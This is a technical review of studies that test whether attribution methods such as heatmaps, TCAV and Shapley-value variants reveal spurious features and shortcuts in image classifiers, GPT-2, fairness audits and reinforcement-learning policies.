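A network trained on these images is likely to use the tag, but the experimenters still have to verify this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take clean images that the network assigns to other groups, add the tag, and count how many predictions switch to pre-puberty. They call this share the *spurious score*:

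$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the class the network predicts for the image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the planted feature added, and $j$ is the class that the feature accompanied in training. A model counts as "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and as "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. The experiments cover only these clear cases and leave out models with scores in between.

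The score tests reliance almost directly, because only the tag changes. But it counts only changes in the predicted class. A normal model may still rely on the tag weakly, if its probabilities shift a little when the tag appears.

An attribution method can fail by missing the tag in a model that uses it, or by flagging the tag in a model that ignores it. A good test needs both kinds of model. If every model in the test used the tag, a method that highlights all tags because of their sharp edges would pass.

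### Heatmaps and a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an engineer who receives a finished model could discover a shortcut that she doesn't already suspect. The features they planted were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their models classified hand X-rays by age group, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starting points.

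The experiments tested four attribution methods, all based on the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The first is the plain gradient, and the second, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients between a black reference image and the actual one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during backpropagation. None of these methods computes Shapley values, so the results are only indirect evidence about the Shapley variants. Integrated Gradients is the most similar to them, because its attributions also add up to the difference between the output and a reference output.

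Each method produces a heatmap of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare heatmaps using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. A score of 1 means that they are identical. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. There are four comparisons:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Sign of failure |
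|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the feature, against a mask that marks only the feature | Low similarity |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model against normal model, on images without the feature | High similarity, because nothing looks unusual |
| False alarm | Normal model against spurious model, on images with the feature | High similarity |
| False alarm against the mask | Normal model on an image with the feature, against the mask | High similarity |

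For the tag, the most informative comparison is between the first and last measures. Both report how closely a heatmap matches the tag, but one is for a model that uses the tag and the other for a model that ignores it:

| Method | Hands: uses / ignores the tag | Knees: uses / ignores | Dogs: uses / ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
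| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Someone who suspects the tag and applies these methods to a tagged image will often see the tag highlighted, but the methods also highlight it when the model ignores it. For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal model than in the spurious one, so a tag highlighted by that method is almost no evidence that the model relies on it. Some of these false alarms may reflect weak reliance that the spurious score doesn't count, though this could hardly explain why the two columns are so close.

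The other measures, with values for hands, knees and dogs in that order, were:

| Method | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known-signal detection, blur | Cause for concern, blur | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 |
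| Integrated Gradients | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.71 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.73 |

Blur is much harder to detect than the tag, even for a user who knows about it. No method's heatmap matched the blurred region with a score above 0.35.

The evidence about unsuspected features is less clear than the paper suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps of ordinary images give the user no warning of the tag. But for three of the four methods, the values for the tag are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity by their own rule. The heatmaps of the two models therefore do differ, but this could warn a user only if they differ more than the heatmaps of two normal networks trained from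 different starting points. The paper doesn't report that baseline.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it was less reliable for blur and couldn't detect features that the user hadn't thought to test.

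### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Similarity scores can't show what people would conclude from an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or a method that ranks influential training images, or they saw only the model's predictions. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings were:

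| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it.

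The explanations did have some effect. Among participants without a warning, all three kinds lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad, participants also rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. Participants became more hesitant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant reviewer might still approve the model.

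Other studies from the same period found similar limits. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues developed a way to control how much a model depends on particular features of its training data. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou's team found attribution methods ineffective for artifacts that people can't easily see. Bastings and colleagues ran a comparable test on text classifiers and found that the best method depended on the task and the planted shortcut.

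### What a classifier can find in heatmaps

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the earlier measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. They replace the human judge with a classifier that takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models. A score of 0.5 is chance, meaning the classifier got no useful information from the explanations.

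The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers often fall well short of this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

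Tests on artificial heatmaps showed what was wrong with the earlier measures. The "ideal" heatmaps highlight the planted stripe whenever a perfect method would, and the "random" ones are pure noise. Known-signal detection was 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the random ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The classifier's accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.512 for the random ones.

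Structural similarity can give unrelated heatmaps a high score, which is a serious problem, but this may depend on how researchers scale the heatmaps. The formula contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and heatmaps whose values are small compared with these constants get a score near 1 even when they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity close to zero for two random images.

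The main experiments used dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The planted features were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. For each planted feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 of each to test it. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients. The hardest images were those that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class it had never accompanied:

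| Planted feature | dSprites: all images | dSprites: hardest images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.675 to 0.887 with explanations based on influential training images, and from 0.569 to 0.744 with those based on concepts, so every kind of explanation contained some information about whether the model was spurious. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost perfect even for heatmaps in which Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

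The experiment doesn't quite test the title's claim that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations. The classifier learns from 70 models with a particular planted feature and is then tested on models with the same feature. An auditor who had 70 such models would already know about the feature. A better test would train the classifier on models that use a square and test it on models that use a stripe.

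The classifier may also be detecting something other than reliance on the planted feature. If a network can identify one class by a stripe, training puts less pressure on it to learn that class's shape, and this could change its heatmaps on all images. That would explain the high accuracy on unrelated images, but an auditor would still not know which feature caused the difference.

The two papers are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that people rarely recognise an unsuspected shortcut from an explanation, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained classifier can detect traces of such a shortcut in explanations.

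### Shapley values for a misleading marker

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) planted a feature to test Shapley values. They trained two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. A red marker appeared in all of the dog images, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images. The marker is therefore associated with dogs and can lead a network to mistake a cat for a dog.

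The inputs were the 64 patches of an 8 × 8 grid, and a fixed baseline replaced the patches outside the coalition. The experiment compares Shapley values with the *least core*, another way of dividing credit. It doesn't compare marginal, conditional and causal values, because its value function uses only that baseline.

The least core requires that no coalition get much less credit than it achieves by itself. If $x(S)$ is the total credit of the patches in $S$ and $N$ is the set of all patches, then

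$$x(N) = v(N), \qquad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } S$$

with $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. Let $D$ be the marker and $C$ the rest of the image. Since $C$ must get at least $v(C) - \varepsilon$, only the remainder is left for the marker:

$$x(D) \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$$

The marker's credit exceeds what it adds to the otherwise complete image by at most $\varepsilon$. If the marker counts as a single input, its Shapley value is instead the average of what it adds when none, some or all of the other patches are visible. If this contribution falls steadily from +0.4 with nothing else visible to −0.4 with everything visible, the Shapley value is zero, although the marker lowers the score of the real image by 0.4.

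Nagarajan and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in their networks. When little evidence of a cat was visible, the marker raised the ResNet's score for "cat" by 0.351 on average. When much was visible, it lowered the score by 0.373. For the transformer, the figures were +0.917 and −1.331. The average credit per marker patch was:

| Network | Shapley | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
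| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 |

The marker has a positive Shapley value for the prediction "cat", even though it makes that prediction less likely in the full image. The calculation is correct, because the marker does support the prediction when most of the cat is hidden. But images with most patches replaced by a baseline are off-distribution, and here they determine the sign of the attribution.

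The marker's credit also depended heavily on how much of the image was visible. In another test, each of the other patches was visible with probability $p$, and the marker's credit was the average amount it added. At $p = 0.2$, this credit was higher than its least-core credit by 0.457 for the ResNet and 1.742 for the transformer, but at $p = 0.8$ it was lower by 0.145 and 0.093, respectively.

However, it isn't clear that the least core is better for detecting reliance. It reflects the marker's effect on the full image more accurately, but it gives the ResNet's marker patches only 0.041, so an auditor who looks for large attributions would be more likely to miss them. The researchers also kept only images in which the marker helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, the pattern for which their theorem predicts a gap. They didn't test a network trained without markers, so the experiment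 can't show how often either method flags a marker that the model ignores.

### Spurious regions in natural photographs

In the same paper, Nagarajan and colleagues looked for such regions in ordinary photographs, using Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which human annotators judged whether the features a classifier uses belong to the main object. They selected regions that most annotators considered separate from the object and that raised the correct class's score in weak contexts but lowered it in strong ones. They found 354 such regions for the ResNet and 108 for the transformer. As controls, they used 200 regions per network that affected the score without this reversal.

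In a photograph of a stove, for example, adding the fire to a largely visible stove lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still got a Shapley value of 3.60, compared with 0.85 from the least core. A flag on a flagpole lowered the "flagpole" score from 9.87 to 7.05 and got 3.76 and 1.77. The averages were:

| Network | Region | Shapley | Least core | Share of regions with a higher Shapley value |
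|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Spurious | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Control | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Spurious | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Control | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The paper suggests that a large gap between the two methods may indicate a shortcut. Flagging every region whose Shapley value is higher than its least-core value would catch about four in five of the spurious regions, but also a third of the controls for the ResNet and two-fifths for the transformer. These rates are probably optimistic, because spurious regions had to show the reversal to be selected and controls could be excluded for showing it. The selection rule also excludes shortcuts that help the prediction in *every* context, which may be more dangerous.

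### SHAP and interventions inside GPT-2

Another way to get ground truth is to intervene on features inside a network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of many features (32,768 in this study), only a few of which are active at once.

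They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained them with marginal SHAP. They then changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. If the attributions are right about GPT-2, features with large attributions should have large effects.

Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the effect was modest, at 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement among attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

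However, SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2, so these numbers don't show that SHAP is wrong about what a model relies on. If a classifier uses a feature that has no effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions, a correct attribution for the classifier counts as an error.

The result for direction in the linear classifier has a simpler explanation. The attributions in this comparison are averages over 2,000 reviews, and for a linear classifier the average attribution of feature $j$ is

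$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\big(\bar x_j^{\text{explained}} - \bar x_j^{\text{background}}\big)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and the two $\bar x_j$ are its average activations in the explained reviews and in the 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the bracket would be zero if the samples were large enough. Its sign is mostly chance. The weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

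Attributions for individual reviews avoid this averaging. Among features active in a given review, these attributions correlated with the direction of the effect at 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network. The corresponding correlations for the averaged attributions were −0.311 and −0.438.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a clause that expresses a sentiment or by deleting the only word that expressed one. They tested whether attributions for the edited sentence identified the features whose activation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

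They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The marginal formula may also contribute. A feature that the deletion switches off has an activation of zero, which is close to the average for most of these features, so its attribution is also close to zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because attributions averaged over many reviews also failed for deletions, at 0.509. Whatever the cause, someone who uses SHAP to explain a sentence shouldn't expect it to find a cue that was deleted from that sentence.

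### Attributions as a test for proxies

Attributions can also serve as input to an automatic audit. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) compute the Shapley values of a model's predictions and train a second model, the inspector, to predict from these values which of two social groups a person belongs to. They score the inspector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

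A simulated test used 10,000 cases with three independent features, the third of which correlated with group membership. An inspector predicted the group from the model's feature attributions. When the target depended on all three features, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the target depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed near 0.5. An inspector given the raw features instead of the attributions produced a false positive in this second case, because the third feature still revealed the group. The attributions therefore helped to separate information in the data from information that the model used.

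Mougan and colleagues then predicted income from US census data and compared racial groups. Their inspector detected differences between the groups that an inspector using only the predictions missed, and it identified education as a strong proxy for race. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that predictions can hide such differences because a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel.

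The inspector detects reliance on inputs that carry information about the group, which may or may not be spurious. Ferrara goes further and treats any success of the inspector as proof that the model treats groups differently. Whether this is right depends on the definition of treatment. A model that uses only education gives two people with the same education the same prediction, whatever their race, but the inspector would still succeed if education differs between the groups.

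The inspector is also a poor measure of how *strongly* a model relies on such an input. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan and colleagues derive the weight that a linear inspector gives to the attribution of the third feature:

$$\psi_3 \approx \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X_3, Z)}{\beta_3\,\mathrm{var}(X_3)}$$

where $Z$ is the group and $\beta_3$ is the model's own coefficient. The smaller the coefficient, the larger the inspector's weight, so the inspector simply scales a faint signal back up. Only a coefficient of zero removes it completely. A penalty on large weights would limit this effect.

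The same paper has a counterexample to an easier test, which looks only at the attribution of the group feature itself. Let $X_1$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let $X_2 = X_1^2$ be the protected feature, and let the model use only $X_1$. The marginal value of $X_2$ is zero, which is correct about reliance. Its conditional value is

$$\phi_2 = \frac{\beta_1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2]$$

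which is zero as well, because positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel. Yet $X_2$ does carry information about the output, since predictions are more extreme when $X_2$ is 4 than when it is 1. A conditional value of zero therefore doesn't rule out a proxy.

### A design that would separate causal from marginal values

None of these experiments used a causal graph for attribution, so they can't show whether causal Shapley values detect a planted feature better than marginal Shapley values do. Planted features would suit such a test because the experimenters know how the features got into the data.

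However, the hospital tag would not be enough. It is related to the bones only through a common cause, the child's age, so causal and marginal values would be the same.

A useful design needs a planted feature that affects another input. Suppose half of the images have a tag, and the experimenters then brighten 90% of the tagged images and 10% of the others. One model outputs 1 for bright images and 0 for dark ones, and ignores the tag. Another outputs 1 for tagged images and 0 for the rest, and ignores brightness. For a bright image with a tag, the Shapley formula gives these attributions:

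| Model relies on | Marginal (tag, brightness) | Conditional (tag, brightness) | Causal (tag, brightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Tag | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

As in the example where answer quality causes length, only marginal values are correct for both models, unless the experimenters split the causal values into direct and indirect effects. All four combinations of tag and brightness occur in the data, so off-distribution inputs would not distort the comparison. A trained network would still be harder to assess than the models in this calculation, because it may rely on both features at once and sampling error could hide a difference of 0.2.

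## Studies of trained policies

Policies differ from image classifiers in two ways that matter for attribution. First, physics often makes a policy's inputs depend on one another. A robot arm's joint angles determine where its gripper is, so a controller that receives both the angles and the gripper's position gets much of the same information twice. Second, a policy's actions affect its later inputs. If a driving policy brakes, for example, its speed input will be lower a moment later. The inputs in a dataset therefore depend on which policy was acting during collection.

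Researchers also have to choose whether to explain the policy's action, an estimate of its future performance, or its actual performance.

### Actions, predictions and returns

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The total reward from some point onward is the return, and many training algorithms also learn a value function, which predicts the return from a given state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier work confused these quantities. They extended the argument two years later in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which defines a value function in the Shapley sense for each of three targets. For the state $x$ and the coalition $S$, they are:

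- Behaviour: the average probability of an action $a$ among the states the policy visits that match $x$ on $S$, or $\mathbb{E}[\pi(X,a) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- Prediction: the average predicted return among the same states, or $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- Outcome: the return from $x$ if the policy sees only the features in $S$ whenever it is in state $x$, and sees everything in all other states.

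Only the first describes how the policy uses its inputs. In one example, an agent on a small grid should go north from every square. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, so learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. The vertical coordinate therefore gets an attribution of −0.5 for the prediction, although the agent would go north regardless of that coordinate.

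The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is always zero. Every square therefore gets zero credit, even though the player has to look at the opponent's marks to know where to block.

Another example shows how the target and the fill-in rule interact. A car passes two junctions with road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination equally fast, but a wrong turn at the second ends the trip. Suppose the policy follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The credit for direction and distance is then:

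| Quantity explained | Fill-in rule | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen turn | Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Probability of the chosen turn | Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Return | Marginal | 0 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Return | Conditional | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

At the first junction, the arrow determines the turn but has no effect on the return, so explaining only the returns would miss the policy's reliance on the arrow. The conditional rows show the usual false alarm for an unused input, because either number on the sign identifies the junction.

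Beechey and colleagues nevertheless prefer the conditional rule. They argue that the marginal rule can evaluate the policy on states that don't exist, and that its guarantee that unused inputs get zero credit rarely matters because neural networks tend to use every input a little. The second argument is weak when the aim is to detect reliance. If a network uses the distance very slightly, an auditor needs to know that the use is slight, but the conditional rule would still give the distance about half the credit. On the first argument, a sign that points right and is marked 2 miles doesn't appear on this route but could easily appear on another.

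Attributions for the return can still show whether an input helps or harms. In a simulated taxi task, Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowered the return, because a taxi that couldn't see the passenger's location was then more likely to head for the destination too early. But a spurious feature that still works in the environment under study will receive a positive attribution.

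*Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to explain the difference between the predicted returns of the best action and an alternative. If a policy always takes the action with the highest predicted return, these differences determine its choice, so they are more closely related to its behaviour than a single prediction is.

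Exact calculations are feasible only for small problems, because each explanation needs an average over all states for every coalition. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which approximates these calculations with trained networks. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look alike once masked, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional value function. A second network learns to output the attributions directly, with coalitions weighted as in KernelSHAP's regression. To explain returns, the method trains one network for all combinations of state and coalition instead of solving a separate learning problem for each.

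FastSVERL can keep updating its explanations as the policy learns. Beechey and Şimşek also consider how to explain a policy from data that another policy collected. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks, trained to the optimum, give exact values for the states the policy visits. Because these values are conditional, even a perfectly trained FastSVERL would split the credit equally between the arrow and the distance.

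### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021; peer-reviewed version 2022) directly compares marginal and causal Shapley values for a policy trained to move a lever from one angle to another with a small robot arm. The start and target angles were random, between −1 and 1 radian, and at least 0.4 radians apart.

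The policy received eight numbers:

- three joint angles, for the shoulder, elbow and wrist
- the opening of the gripper
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever
- the lever's current angle
- the target angle

It returned four actions. Three moved the joints, and the fourth opened or closed the gripper. The arm could also rotate at its base, but the researchers left this joint out because its correct angle is easy to calculate.

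They trained the policy with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which trains one network to choose actions and another to guide the first. The reward was −1 at every step until the lever was within 0.025 radians of the target. Because this reward gives little guidance early in training, they added Hindsight Experience Replay, a technique for learning from sparse rewards. They trained the policy first in a fast simulator and then in a more realistic one, and tested it on the real arm for 15 episodes.

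Remman and colleagues chose three moments from two of these episodes and used the other episodes as background data. They explained all four actions at each moment, once with KernelSHAP and once with "causal SHAP", their Python version of the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. For causal SHAP, they used this partial ordering:

1. target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. gripper opening and the two distances
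4. lever angle

They assumed that features within a group influence each other and share no hidden cause.

Remman and colleagues considered the target angle causally unconnected to the other features, but the software required every feature to have a place in the causal ordering. They put the target angle first because the other features would have received credit for influencing it if it came later. They expected the algorithm to find that its indirect effect was about zero. The ordering also implied that the joints affect the gripper's opening, which they said is not necessarily true.

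The results for the three moments were:

| Event | What the arm was doing | KernelSHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Pushing the lever with the gripper closed | More credit to the distances | More credit to the joint angles, and slightly less to the lever angle |
| Grasping | Closing the gripper on the lever | High credit to the lever angle, and generally more to the distances | Lowest credit overall to the lever angle, and generally more to the joint angles |
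| Pulling | Pulling the lever towards the target | Over half of all credit to the two distances for three of the four actions | More credit to the joint angles |

In the pushing event, both methods gave the gripper's opening the least credit for the joint movements, and in both, nearly every feature counted towards keeping the gripper closed. There were exceptions to the general pattern when the arm grasped the lever. Both methods gave the elbow angle about the same credit, and KernelSHAP gave the wrist angle more credit for the wrist movement than the other method did.

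The disagreement over the lever angle is the most striking, because an auditor who trusted causal SHAP would conclude that the policy hardly uses the lever's position while grasping it. Remman and colleagues call this "curious", since the position should matter a lot. They attribute it to causal SHAP passing some of the lever's credit to the features above it in the ordering.

The same explanation applies to the joints and the distances. The joint angles determine the gripper's position, and so its distance from a lever whose base stays in place. Even if the policy used only the distances, causal values would give the joints credit for influencing them. The general shift of credit towards the joints is therefore expected from the ordering, whatever the network had learned.

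Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition. They argue that the joint angles should be among the most important features because the policy needs to know where the joints are to control them. This argument explains why a good controller would use the joint angles, but doesn't show that this controller does. Intuition also favours KernelSHAP on the lever angle in the grasping event. Remman and colleagues didn't plant a spurious feature or change the network's inputs one at a time to see which ones affected its actions. Their study shows that the two methods can give very different explanations of a real policy, but not which explanation correctly identifies the features the policy relies on.

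The causal assumptions are also doubtful. The policy commands each joint separately, so the joint angles probably correlate largely because they share a common cause, the policy that coordinates them. The "influence each other" setting instead treats the correlation as an effect of one joint on another.

The target angle is also correlated with the lever angle in the background data, because the policy moves the lever towards the target over an episode, although changing the target angle moves nothing at that instant. The two methods gave the target similar attributions, which Remman and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithm found no indirect effect. Reporting direct and indirect effects separately would have been a better check.

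The 2021 version mistakenly says at one point that marginal values represent only indirect effects, though its abstract correctly says direct effects. Beechey and colleagues later listed the study among those that implicitly assume independent features, which is true of its KernelSHAP part but not of its causal part.

### Policies that copy the wrong cue

Stronger evidence about reliance comes from studies that change what the policy sees or the environment it acts in. Several concern imitation learning, in which a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. A policy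 can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians in the road. Such a policy does well on recorded data but fails when it drives.

They reproduced this by planting a feature, the expert's previous action, in five control tasks and games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with and without the feature had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But on the tasks where the paper plots results against the amount of data, policies with the feature needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the feature lowered the prediction error but also reduced the score.

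De Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in a realistic video game. One policy saw the car's past positions and the other didn't:

| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

These experiments didn't test any attribution method, but a small calculation shows how the Shapley variants would treat the brake light. Suppose a pedestrian is present in half of the recorded moments, the light matches the pedestrian's presence in 90% of them, and the policy copies the light. We explain its failure to brake when a pedestrian is present and the light is off. With the recordings as background data, the marginal Shapley values for the probability of braking are 0 for the pedestrian and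 −0.5 for the light, which correctly shows that the policy relies only on the light. The causal values, computed with a graph in which pedestrians cause braking and braking turns on the light, are +0.2 and −0.7. They make the policy seem to respond a little to pedestrians, although it ignores them.

Marginal values also fail if the background data come from the policy's own driving. A policy that brakes only when the light is on never brakes if the light starts off, so the light never comes on. With the light off in every background row, its attribution is exactly zero. Episodes of the trained policy can therefore hide a shortcut that the policy's own behaviour keeps constant, though they are a natural choice of background data and Remman and colleagues used them. For an imitation policy, the demonstrations are safer.

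De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset of the features. They then run these policies, record the returns, and fit a linear regression, similar to KernelSHAP's, that predicts the return from which features were visible. A negative coefficient means the policy does better without that feature. Unlike KernelSHAP, the method uses a network that has learned to act with features missing, so the coefficients show which features help a policy trained to use them, not how much the original policy relies on each. When an expert is available, one can instead ask the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

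Later methods need less access to the environment or less knowledge of the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that copy the previous action, using only recorded data for training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start the system in chosen states and use the results to decide which features to mask. They prove that under certain assumptions their algorithm never masks a feature that influences the expert, and they apply it to two simulated control tasks.

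*ReCCoVER* (2022), by Gajcin and Dusparic, is a method for auditing an agent before deployment by testing it in alternative environments to find where its reasoning depends on a spurious correlation. It also trains a policy that can act on different subsets of the features. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory. They examined only critical states and a limited set of alternative environments, and did parts of the procedure by hand. The number of feature subsets also makes the method hard to apply to larger problems.

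None of these methods uses attributions to predict what an intervention will do. De Haan and colleagues' test environments would suit a comparison of Shapley variants because the previous action was planted in them, so the right answer is known.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested attributions by changing the environment, though it used saliency maps rather than Shapley values. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a policy's output. The paper also found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that cited such maps as evidence. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

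In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which is the basis for a well-known claim that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If they have, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game whose internal state they could edit. They moved the bricks sideways in one test and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle in another. The saliency did not consistently follow the tunnel to its new position.

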